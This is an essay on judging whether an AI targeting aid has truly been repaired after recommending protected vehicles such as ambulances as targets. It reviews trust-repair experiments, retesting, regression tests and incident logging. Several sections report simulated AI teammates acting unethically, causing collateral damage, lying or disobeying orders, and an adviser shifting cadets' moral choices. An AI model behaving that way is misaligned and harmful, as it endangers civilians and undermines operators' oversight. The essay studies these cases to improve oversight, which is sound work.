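# Evidence that an AI system has improved after an ethical failure, and when operators should trust it again

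## What has to be shown after an ethical failure

Soldiers, doctors and many other people now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise them or act on their behalf. Such a system can do something morally or legally wrong, such as recommending that a gun crew fire on an ambulance. Typically the developer then changes the system and reports that the problem is gone. The operators, meaning the people or unit using the system, must decide whether to rely on it again, and on what evidence.

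An ethical failure is an act or recommendation by the system that breaks a moral or legal rule its operators hold it to, whether or not the task succeeded. A performance error is a failure to do the task well that breaks no such rule. A targeting aid that overlooks a tank behind a barn has made a performance error. If it recommends striking the ambulance parked next to the tank, it has failed ethically, even if the strike also destroys the tank. The same blurred image could lead to either mistake, so the technical cause does not determine which kind it was.

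Researchers who study how people lose trust make a similar distinction. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots, follows Kim and colleagues in separating competence violations (inability or error) from integrity violations (dishonesty or moral failure). The match is only partial, because "integrity" suggests a motive, and we can tell that a targeting aid broke a rule without assuming it has motives.

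A system can do its task well and still fail ethically. Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, put 40 teams, each with two people and one autonomous teammate, through three simulated missions. In each mission the teammate acted either ethically or unethically. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, describe the unethical version: the team had instructions to avoid collateral damage in an air-to-ground strike, and the AI carried out a strike that caused a lot of it. Participants rated the unethical teammate as much less ethical and trusted it less. But the teammate's conduct was unrelated to the team's score, and teams with the unethical teammate recorded shorter times. A supervisor who saw only scores and times would have found no reason to withdraw the unethical teammate. Forty teams are too few to show that ethical conduct never affects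 scores, and a score measures only what its designers chose to count.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of people teamed with AI and found that researchers examined performance most often, followed by trust. Neither directly measures whether a system follows the rules, which limits how much the research literature can help here.

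### An invented example

Suppose an AI system analyses imagery and recommends targets to a crew, which decides whether to fire. In 400 recorded cases, a vehicle that the law of war protects from attack, such as an ambulance, was near a military target. The system recommended attacking the protected vehicle in 4 of those cases, or 1%. The developer then changes the system and offers it to the crew again.

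The case is invented, but this kind of tool is real. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the Pentagon announced that month that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

The 400 cases matter as much as the 4 failures because they are the aid's exposure, the number of occasions on which it could have failed in this way. Suppose the aid had also handled 9,600 cases with no protected vehicle in view. The developer could then truthfully report 4 ethical failures in 10,000 cases, or 0.04%, but the extra cases gave the aid no opportunity to pick an ambulance. Likewise, a clean record is the number of exposures since the fix without a recurrence, so a month in a district without ambulances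 adds nothing to it.

A fix here means any change meant to stop the failure. The developer might retrain the model, write new rules into the software, narrow the aid's task, filter its output, or give the crew a new procedure. Lyons and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describe a general form of output filtering that engineers call run time assurance, in which a separate component checks a complex system's output and overrides it when it crosses a set limit. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way, taking control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Lyons and colleagues think the method has a place in narrow applications, but they point out that ethical principles are difficult to write as precisely as "do not hit the ground".

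### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the system, and trustworthiness is how well the system's actual behaviour justifies that reliance. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) describes trust as influenced but not determined by trustworthiness, because other factors, such as the user's expertise and personality, also affect it. Operators can therefore regain confidence in a system that hasn't improved, or keep refusing to use one that has been properly repaired.

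*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted if it results from trustworthiness, so that changing the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. By this test, the crew's trust in the targeting aid is unwarranted if they would be just as confident had the developer changed nothing, even if the aid now works properly.

The best evidence that restored trust does not prove repair comes from *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), an experiment with 300 participants. Participants judged an AI's attempts to name shapes or animals, some familiar and some obscure. The experimenters scripted the answers, without a real model, to be right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. On a seven-point scale, average trust fell after the second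 phase from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shapes task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animals task. Before the third phase, participants read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or nothing. The update notice came with a six-second pause to make it look authentic.

Participants who read the update notice ended with more trust than they had started with, and about 0.7 points more than those who had read nothing. Accuracy recovered in every group, so some of the returning trust had a good basis. But all the groups saw the same accuracy, so the difference between them came from the notice, a sentence on a screen. The mistakes in this experiment were performance errors about pictures, and the result may not fully carry over to a system that has recommended killing the wrong people. It still shows that an announcement can raise trust by itself.

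*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* attributes the effect of such updates to showing that the system has actually improved, but Pareek and colleagues held the improvement constant and varied only the message.

Other experiments also suggest that people's view of a robot can recover without evidence that it has been fixed. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants' ratings of a bathing robot dropped when it began to make errors, then climbed almost back to their starting level, although nobody had repaired the robot and the errors continued. The cause is unclear, but people may have found the errors mild. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the explanation that best restored trust blamed the robot's failure on outside factors. That explanation gives the listener no reason to think that anyone has changed the robot.

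People can sincerely report that they trust a system without specifying what they trust it to do. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute on aviators and AI divides trust into performance, operations and ethics, and there is slight evidence that people distinguish some of these. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust in a small humanoid robot fell sharply after the robot violated participants' trust (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Only 14 people provided usable data, so performance trust may have changed too. A crew member who says "I trust it again" might mean only that they trust the aid to find tanks.

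Operators' trust still matters, because a sound AI system is no help if nobody will use it, and a user who judges an AI well will use it better. But as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes, the user's ability to judge the AI does not make it more accurate or reliable.

### Four claims behind "we fixed it"

A developer who says that the aid works properly now could mean any of these:

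1. We found the cause.
2. This failure will not recur.
3. Related failures have also become rarer.
4. Nothing else got worse.

A developer can support its explanation of a failure by testing predictions that follow from it. Suppose the developer believes that the aid picked ambulances when mud covered the red cross. If that is right, the old version should fail more often on muddy ambulances than on clean ones, and cleaning the emblem in the recorded images should make the four bad recommendations disappear. If those recommendations remain, the developer has found a defect, but it may not be the one that caused them.

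A retest checks whether this failure will recur by running the repaired system again on the case in which it failed, or on close copies of it. An aid that still picks the ambulance in any of the four recorded cases has not been repaired. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have used those same cases to build the fix. Close copies help somewhat, but a failure that occurred once in a hundred cases will usually not appear in a short test even if nothing has been repaired. A clean record in use is also evidence about whether the failure will recur, provided that someone has counted how often the system faced cases in which it could have failed this way.

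Related failures are those an operator would regard as the same wrong in a different setting. The ambulance might appear at night on a thermal camera, or have no emblem because a village improvised it from a van. The protected object might be a field hospital or a medic on foot. The relevant evidence is re-evaluation, which means testing the repaired system on a wide range of cases that were not used in the fix. Showing that related failures have become rarer also requires testing the old version on the same cases, because a low failure rate in the new version may show only that the cases were easy.

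Evidence for the claim that nothing else got worse comes from a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. For example, the aid could stop recommending ambulances by making no recommendations whenever a white vehicle is in view, and the crew would then miss real threats. An overall score can hide this kind of damage. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an older research piece on updates, gives the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnosis model mainly for her older patients, for whom it has been 95% accurate. An update then raises accuracy across all patients to 98%. If one patient in ten is older and the new version is right about everyone else, its accuracy for older patients has fallen to 80%.

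One of these claims can be true when the others are not. A filter that blocks every recommendation to target a vehicle with a red cross might end the failure even if nobody knows why the aid chose ambulances, but it would not protect an improvised ambulance without the marking. A developer may also understand the cause exactly and have no remedy that works. An operator who hears "it's fixed" would do well to ask which claim the developer is making, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all four.

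The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence. The aid stays off by default if the developer must make the case for using it, and stays on by default if doubters must make the case against it. People disagree about who should bear this burden in combat. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the system returns to use. A crew might accept four passed retests for an aid that sorts supply photographs but require far more evidence for one that recommends targets.

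### Why "it has learned its lesson" can mislead

People have a way of thinking about wrongdoers who improve, but it may not apply to machines. For example, a surgeon who once operated drunk and has since stopped drinking is still the same surgeon. She remembers what she did, and her twenty years of good operations still count as evidence of her skill.

Which parts of an AI system stay the same depends on the fix. If the developer added a filter, the model underneath is unchanged and would pick the ambulance again if the filter missed it. If the crew received a new procedure, the aid has not changed at all. Retraining comes closest to learning in the everyday sense, but it changes the numerical parameters that produce all of the model's outputs, so a change aimed at ambulances can also shift what the model does with trucks. The retrained model may be better described as a new version than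 as a reformed individual.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) nonetheless reports five studies, with 1,167 participants, in which people used algorithms more when these carried a "learning" label. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) propose that an algorithm's errors, which normally put people off, raise trust when people see them as opportunities for the algorithm to learn. Military users may respond in a similar way. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed US Air Force pilots for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, and the pilots would expect a machine teammate to indicate after an ethical failure that it is improving or plans to. Lyons and colleagues consider this way of thinking dangerous because treating an AI as ethical encourages people to expect training to guarantee good behaviour. They would place the responsibility on the people and the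 AI as a combined system.

If the repaired aid is a new version, the old record applies to it only in part. The 4 bad recommendations and 396 good ones do not show whether the new version is safe. A retrained version has not yet faced any of the 396 cases that the old one handled well, though the developer can rerun them all as a regression test. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, addresses the general problem. Engineers have long used an older system's failure history to assess its replacement, mostly for mechanical equipment and hardware, but the paper notes that doing so for software raises additional difficulties. Its full title calls the replacement "thought-to-be-better", a description that also fits a repaired aid.

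The same question arises in military policy. Before the Pentagon revised its rules on autonomous weapons in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asked it to define how senior reviewers should handle retrained models. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) partly answers this. It requires the armed services to test any changes made after a system's initial operational testing. A modified autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval, but whether a modest retraining meets that threshold is open to argument. The directive may be out of date, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's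 *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The 2023 directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It may therefore not cover an aid that only recommends targets to a crew, in which case it would not require anyone to test a changed version before the crew gets it back.

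## What operators ask for and what restores their trust

If no rule requires anyone to test a changed aid before the crew gets it back, much depends on what the crew asks for. Lopez and colleagues came close to asking military operators about this directly. They interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning they followed a list of topics but allowed digressions, and the researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

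### What pilots say they would want

The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that is still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they felt that the machine had matured, such an act would probably lower their trust.

The difference may be that blame shifts as the machine matures. While the machine is still developing under a pilot's supervision, a bad recommendation reflects partly on that supervision. With a mature machine, the pilot has presumably stopped checking everything, and a bad recommendation shows that this was a mistake. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* offers a rough parallel. Participants in its experiment trusted lower-ranking teammates more than higher-ranking ones and, among human-like teammates, blamed the higher-ranking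 ones more.

A repaired targeting aid is hard to place in this scheme. It was already in use when it recommended the four ambulances as targets, so its crew probably regarded it as mature. If the developer then retrains it, the crew might see it as a beginner again and excuse a fifth ambulance as part of growing up, though the harm would be the same. The crew may also, sensibly, check every recommendation, as parents watch small children more closely. The danger is that the crew will excuse the aid's mistakes as a beginner's without supervising it like one.

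To regain their trust in the machine after a violation, the pilots would want some indication that it is improving. They would also want to understand how it processes information, although they doubted that they could. Fourteen interviews can show the kinds of things pilots say, but not how common each view is in the air force. The pilots were also predicting their own reactions, which people do not always do well.

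Both wishes are open to interpretation. A pilot who wants to understand the aid might want to know how it recognises vehicles in general, or why it picked this ambulance on this day. An indication of improvement could be a folder of test results or a single line of text.

Combat leaves little time for explanations. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that a recommendation with a rationale, a confidence level and the next action may then be more useful than an exhaustive account. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how haste could hide an ethical failure. In its example, a drone's AI rapidly gives its supervising pilot a list of targets, and the pilot doesn't notice that one is a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. Pilots would therefore have to get most of the understanding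 they want on the ground, before the aid goes back into use, when somebody can go through the failed cases slowly.

### Views from people who had worked with an offending machine

In one of the two studies in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (Textor, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), participants did a team task with a simulated autonomous teammate that committed ethical violations and then apologised or issued a denial. The researchers interviewed the participants in focus groups afterwards. The participants thought worse of the teammate and trusted it less, and neither the apology nor the denial repaired the damage. Yet they said they could still trust it to perform tasks.

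This distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to act on. The aid produces a single list of recommended targets, and a crew that keeps trusting it "for the task" will still occasionally be given an ambulance as a target. A crew with enough time and imagery could act on the distinction by checking for itself whether each vehicle is protected and leaving the rest to the aid.

In the other study, participants read scenarios in which an AI recommended actions that either respected or broke a set of ethical principles. Violations affected both how ethical people thought the AI was and how much they trusted it, but only the ethics ratings depended on the kind of violation. This suggests that a fall in trust may show a commander that the crew is unhappy with the aid, but not which rule it broke. A later rise won't show which problem has gone away either. A commander who wants to know what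 the crew thinks of the aid's ethics should ask about that separately.

### Trust during 200 hours of flight tests

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines what people did while an autonomous system was flying them, rather than what they said in interviews or focus groups. An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a person on board. This one was a two-seat light aeroplane with an autonomy system from the Canadian company Ribbit. The researchers reviewed about 200 hours of flight-test data from 2021 to 2023.

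Two test pilots and three engineers from the original flights reviewed cockpit video alongside the flight data. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control, which Wang and colleagues call the trust threshold. The human takes over when the threshold exceeds their trust.

The threshold varied widely within a single flight. It was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft was slow and little could go wrong, although a pilot sometimes took over because the system taxied more gently than a person would. It rose during take-off, when the video shows the pilot's hand hovering over the autopilot's disengage switch, and was highest during landing. In cruise, trust rose slowly because the system consistently held its path more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride.

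The one exception was a test of the aircraft's stability, in which crews deliberately rock it back and forth at different speeds. The pilots accepted larger and faster motions when they were flying than when the system was, even though they knew it could control the aircraft more finely. Knowing that a machine is better at a task evidently does not always make people comfortable letting it do the task.

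For the targeting crew, the idea of a threshold is probably more useful than any of the measurements. A crew might trust the aid enough to use it on a column of tanks in open desert but not nearly enough to use it on a street outside a hospital, even if neither the aid nor the crew's opinion of it has changed. Any question about whether the crew trusts the aid again should therefore specify where. Everett, Claessens and Knöchel distinguish trust from trusting behaviour, and a crew that claims full confidence while double-checking every vehicle shows that the two can differ.

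The flight tests covered normal operations, so they provide little evidence about recovery after a failure. The sample was five people. They judged their past trust partly from signs such as how often they had disengaged the autopilot, so their trust estimates cannot independently explain those disengagements. Five of the seven authors work for Ribbit.

The slow growth of trust in cruise agrees with the U.S. Naval Institute article on aviators and AI, which attributes trust to repeated interactions, transparency and continuous diagnostics. Experience may also make operators more discerning. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that low trust in one part of a system can reduce trust in the whole, but that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones.

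However, people learn from experience mostly about things that happen often. A pilot sees how well an autopilot holds its course during every minute of cruise. A crew using a targeting aid gets plenty of feedback on how it handles tanks. If the aid wrongly picks one ambulance in a hundred, ordinary use gives the crew almost no feedback on that failure.

### Apologies, denials and explanations

In the 40-team experiment by Schelble and colleagues, the autonomous teammate either apologized or issued a denial after its act in each mission. Neither response effectively restored trust after an unethical act. Participants lost trust in their team as a whole as well as in the autonomous teammate.

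The teammate behaved unethically in all three missions, so a participant who heard it apologise after the first then watched it offend again in the second. People may have rejected the apologies because the failure was ethical, or because the machine kept doing what it had apologised for, which would be a sensible reaction. The results therefore don't establish that apologies fail after ethical failures. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare a machine that offends once, apologises and then behaves well with one that does the same without apologising.

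The focus groups in Textor and colleagues' study add some support, since their findings are consistent with the experiment's. This support is weaker than it looks because the two studies share several authors and both used simulated teammates with the same two responses. A study from a different laboratory, using a different task, would add more.

Explanations have mixed effects too. In an online experiment, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) gave participants scenarios in which an AI teammate explained its actions. An explanation raised trust when the AI had disobeyed an order and lowered it when the AI had lied. Perhaps an explanation can give a good reason for disobeying, whereas explaining a lie mainly draws attention to it. The participants were responding to how acceptable the explanation sounded, but an operator deciding whether to use an aid again also has to know whether the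 explanation is true.

### Wrong advice in a house search

The most detailed numbers on soldiers come from *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022). The researchers ran the same online experiment with 64 civilians and with 65 military participants recruited through the Ministry of Defence. Each participant watched first-person videos of a search through two abandoned buildings, with a small drone flying ahead. At the start of each floor, the drone reported whether it had detected danger.

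On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, such as a laser booby trap. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, and the searcher walked into either a thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which turned out to be a dud. The drone then blamed a faulty sensor and said it was sorry for putting them in danger to half the participants, and said nothing to the rest. On the third floor, it again reported that the way was clear, and participants gave their final trust rating before learning whether this was true.

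The ratings used a six-point scale, and these were the averages:

| Group | Before the error | After the error | After the next advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Trust fell steeply in both groups. By the last rating, civilians had regained about a third of the trust they had lost, and military participants had regained about half.

The apology helped restore civilians' trust, which rose by 0.80 points when the drone apologised and by 0.34 when it did not. Among the military participants, the difference was not statistically significant. In a debriefing, a few of them said that soldiers commonly admit that they were wrong or misjudged a situation, but that "I am sorry" is unusual. Kox and colleagues also consider whether an apology might hurt trust by drawing attention to the error. The result does not prove that apologies have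 no effect on soldiers, because the two military subgroups had only 35 and 30 people, and the researchers analysed civilians and soldiers separately instead of testing whether they differed. It is still a good reason not to assume that findings from students and online volunteers apply to soldiers.

The recovery without an apology is harder to explain. When participants gave their second rating, they knew that the drone had been right once and wrong once. They had learned nothing more about its accuracy by the third, because nobody had yet told them whether its latest advice was correct. Kox and colleagues suggest that the absence of new hazards may have reassured people. A crew could be reassured in the same way by a quiet week in which the repaired aid never encountered an ambulance.

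Each participant in the experiment also saw one drone that stated its certainty as a percentage and one that did not. Both groups had more trust in the drone that gave a percentage (3.62 against 3.36 for civilians, 3.54 against 3.35 for the military). Among civilians, trust also fell less after the error when the drone gave a percentage.

This reaction is partly reasonable. A report that a floor is clear "with 70% certainty" warns the operator that it may well be wrong, and if the figure is accurate, about three in ten such reports will be. However, the experimenters had scripted the percentages, so the drone gained extra trust from a number that had no connection to its actual accuracy. With a real aid, an operator could collect all the cases in which it reported 70% certainty and count how many turned out to be right.

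The drone's performance error in this experiment endangered the person who was rating it. When a targeting aid recommends an ambulance as a target, the people in danger are somewhere else, and the crew may never learn of the mistake. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral dissertation (Kox, 2025), describes a trust violation as essentially any behaviour by an AI that lowers a person's trust in it. By that definition, an unlawful recommendation that nobody notices is not a trust violation, so research on trust repair does not address it.

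### Whether a moral failing costs more trust than a mistake

To compare the two kinds of failure fairly, an experimenter has to make them equally costly. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a game that does this. A person and a robot search an area for hidden targets over 10 to 15 rounds. There is a score for the team and another for each individual, and three kinds of target:

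- a gold star adds 100 points to the team's score
- a red circle takes 100 points from the team's score
- a pink triangle takes 100 points from the team's score and adds 100 to the individual score of whoever picks it

A robot that picks red circles should look incompetent and one that picks pink triangles should look selfish, but the team loses the same amount either way. In Schelble and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, teams with an unethical teammate finished faster, so the two conditions differed in speed as well as ethics.

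The game also measures what people do. After each round, and before seeing what the robot has found, the person chooses whether to add the robot's points to the team's total or discard them. Khavas and colleagues planned to recruit 100 people online and another 60 in the laboratory. Their paper contains no results, but its method is useful here. A military version could keep the penalty for an error constant and change only whether the wrongly chosen vehicle was a wreck or an ambulance.

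Khavas and colleagues had reason to expect a difference between failures of integrity and failures of competence. They cite research by Skowronski and Carlston on how people judge one another, which found that people give more weight to good performances than to bad ones when they assess competence, but more weight to bad acts than to good ones when they assess integrity. People will judge a mathematician able after one brilliant proof, no matter how many of her other attempts failed, and judge a cashier dishonest after one theft, no matter how many days he left the till alone. Khavas and colleagues also cite a 2018 report by Clark at the Naval Postgraduate School, according to which automated systems lose more trust after violations of integrity than after violations of competence.

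It is less clear whether people *should* judge a machine this way, because how much a single ethical failure should count against the aid depends on its cause. We hold the theft against the cashier because it reveals a willingness to steal that was probably there on the honest days too. If the aid picked an ambulance because mud covered the red cross, the failure reveals a problem with muddy emblems but is little evidence of how the aid treats an ambulance whose emblem is visible. But if its training rewarded it for destroying targets and gave hardly any weight to protected status, the cashier comparison is fairly good, because the defect was present in all 400 cases and showed in only 4.

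### Recovery over time

Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude from their review that trust drops quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. *When Robots Say No* describes an earlier experiment on physical work with a robot in which trust rose slightly from one measurement to the next and fell by more after each mistake. This pattern makes sense when failures are rare, because a single failure then carries far more information than a single success.

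There is less evidence on recovery after ethical violations. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) formed teams of two people and an AI teammate secretly played by a researcher. The AI acted ethically or unethically in three missions, and participants rated their trust after each one. Unethical acts affected nearly all measures of trust, which covered monitoring, confidence and fear. By the third mission, however, trust in the AI had returned to its level in the first.

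The study does not show that trust returned to its level before any violation, because the first rating came after the first mission, when the AI had already acted. And if the AI was still behaving unethically in the third mission, as the design suggests, trust came back without any improvement in its conduct. Participants may have become used to its behavior.

This finding is compatible with the 40-team experiment, in which apologies and denials failed. That experiment tested whether a message repaired trust, while this study followed trust over several missions, and familiarity can raise trust considerably even when a message has no effect. A commander who saw a crew grow comfortable with an offending aid over a few weeks would need to rule out familiarity as the cause before taking that comfort as a good sign.

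The best-known laboratory study of whether good conduct restores trust is *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), which examined trust between people rather than trust in machines. It found that a consistent series of trustworthy actions could restore trust after untrustworthy behaviour, and that a promise to change sped up the recovery. But when the offender had also deceived the other person, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behaviour.

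Applying this to a targeting aid takes some care, because recommending an ambulance as a target is not a lie, and nothing in the invented case suggests that the aid deceived anyone. The developer is the party most able to deceive the crew. If it announces a fix it has not made, or keeps quiet about a known failure, and the crew finds out, the 2006 result suggests that later good performance may not completely restore the crew's trust. Their remaining distrust would be partly justified, because they rely on the developer's test reports and would have less reason to believe them, but it would also be a loss if the next fix were real.

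*When Robots Say No* points out that search-and-rescue teams often form on the spot, so people have to work with robots they have never used before. They depend on a provisional "swift trust" and have to rebuild it quickly after any disruption. Researchers therefore look for messages that restore trust fast. The same urgency is a reason for operators to establish whether the robot works before an emergency, since during one the crew will have little besides the message to judge it by.

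### What these experiments cannot show

None of the experiments on apologies, denials and explanations involved a repaired machine. The researchers scripted a simulated teammate or drone to misbehave, then measured how people felt about it. This is a sound way to find out what persuades people, but it can't show what ought to persuade them, because there was no fact about whether the machine had improved.

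An experiment to address this would need four groups of crews. Two groups would work with an aid that its developer had repaired, and two with an aid that the developer had left alone. Within each pair, one group would hear that the aid had been repaired and the other would hear nothing. Comparing the groups would show whether the crews' trust followed the repair or the announcement. Pareek and colleagues' experiment with the update notice covers only half of this design, because accuracy recovered in every group.

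The full version would be difficult to run because an unrepaired aid with a 1% failure rate would make no mistakes in about 60% of sessions with 50 ambulances. Crews in those sessions could not tell it from a repaired aid. This would be a bigger problem for a real crew hoping to judge a repair by using the aid for an afternoon than for the experimenter.

The experiments were also short, and nobody's life was at stake. Kox and colleagues' participants watched about five minutes of video and made no decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, 62 US military cadets took part in command-and-control exercises over three months with an adviser that helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a human for the other 21.

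At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. After the cadets chose, the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for the robot adviser (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

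Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds just from being asked twice. Even so, the study raises a problem for using operators' approval as evidence that an aid's ethics are sound. The operators' moral judgement is supposed to be the check on the aid. If several months of working with the aid, or even one recommendation from it, can shift that judgement, a crew may find nothing wrong with its recommendations because their own views have moved towards the aid's. It would help to have people who have never worked with the aid judge some of the same cases.

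### How the pilots' requests compare with what moved people

Pareek and colleagues' update notice, which raised trust, is the closest thing in the experiments to the indication of improvement that the pilots expect. So there is some agreement between what pilots say they want and what works on people. This is uncomfortable, because a developer could satisfy the pilots' request as they phrased it by adding a sentence to the screen. The pilots would presumably say they meant real improvement, and they would do better to ask for it in those words.

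The wish to understand the machine's processing has no such counterpart. The drone in the house search named a faulty sensor as the cause, but it did not say the sensor had been repaired, and participants could not check whether the sensor was really to blame. None of these studies tested whether a true, checkable account of an ethical failure affects trust differently from a false one that sounds just as good. That test would matter more to operators than another comparison of apologies with denials.

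The pilots' patience with immature machines does not match the experiments very well either. Participants in both of Schelble's studies worked with a new teammate and trusted it less when it acted unethically. Perhaps nobody told them that it was still learning, so they did not think of it as immature. Or people may be less forgiving when they have just watched a strike cause needless damage than when they imagine one in an interview.

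Some researchers are moving away from treating lost trust as something to win back. Kox argues in a dissertation that the aim of working with AI is not to maximise trust, citing the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator was streaming a television show. Kargarnovin and colleagues recommend that AI teammates make their reasoning and corrective actions visible when trust is at risk, and avoid social cues that inflate expectations. An apology in a warm human voice could easily be such a cue.

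*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes aiming for "trust satisficing", meaning enough trust for the task at hand, and allows for lowering people's trust where necessary. If trust is too low for a task, the human can take over some of the robot's functions. After the mission, the team reviews logs of what each person and robot did, what was happening around them, and the system's estimates of people's trust. The team also considers what would have happened if they had acted differently. The debrief can then identify when someone ignored a robot teammate they should have used, or relied on it too much.

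This proposal has not been tested, and the review's main purpose is to improve the system's estimates of human trust. But a targeting crew could use the same kind of debrief to compare its confidence in the aid with the aid's actual recommendations, which none of the apology experiments let participants do. Someone would have to establish afterwards what each vehicle really was.

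## Finding the cause and retesting the failed case

A debrief can establish that a vehicle was an ambulance, but learning why the aid picked it and whether the repaired aid would pick it again takes more work. Investigators have to save the evidence, reproduce the failure, find the cause, change one thing, and run the old and new versions on the same inputs.

### Saving the evidence

If the developer sends out a patch on the evening of the failure and overwrites the old version, nobody can rerun the old version to show that the new one behaves differently.

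In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for investigators, for both the model and the software around it, along with the exact version and a log of changes in each release. They also recommend keeping settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in a model's output so that others can repeat the run. A targeting unit would also need to keep the original image, the database entries as they stood at the time, and a record of what the crew saw and did.

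Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under a policy like that, if a unit learned after six weeks that it had fired on an ambulance, the logs would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents could be more severe, which would cover targeting.

### Reproducing the failure

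To reproduce the failure, investigators give the old version the saved inputs and see whether it recommends the ambulance again. If it does, they can experiment on the failure, but often it doesn't, at least at first.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users. One came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next word, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The engineers confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the related change there as a precaution.

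That was a sensible decision, but no retest could show that it had repaired Sonnet 4. A retest is informative only if the old version fails it. If the old version passes too, we would expect the new version to pass even without a fix.

The old version doesn't have to fail every time. Suppose the aid's output is partly random, and the old version picks the ambulance in 15 of 50 replays of the failed case. If the new version picks it in none of 50, the fix has almost certainly changed something, because a difference that large would occur less than once in 100,000 tries if both versions were equally likely to fail.

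Investigators who can't reproduce a failure may be testing under the wrong conditions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a programming assistant that had become forgetful. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Both of Anthropic's cases involved performance errors, but similar conditions could hide an ethical failure. Investigators should therefore test the build the crew used, on the crew's equipment, with whatever else was running at the time.

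If the failure still won't recur, the developer can add a filter and test it directly by feeding it the recorded recommendation to attack the ambulance. If the filter blocks the recommendation, that shows only that it works on that output.

### Finding the cause

A bad recommendation can start almost anywhere between the camera and the crew, and each possible cause suggests a different experiment:

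| Suspected cause | An experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Replay the case with a sharper image of the same scene |
| Stored data | Correct the database entry and replay the case |
| Training data | Retrain a copy on many more pictures of ambulances |
| Objective | Retrain a copy with a heavier penalty for picking protected vehicles |
| Instructions | Remove one line of the written instructions at a time |
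| Interface | Show other crews the same output in a different layout |
| Crew procedure | Have other crews work through the case with an extra check |

The two retraining experiments are the hardest to interpret, because retraining changes much else besides the thing under suspicion.

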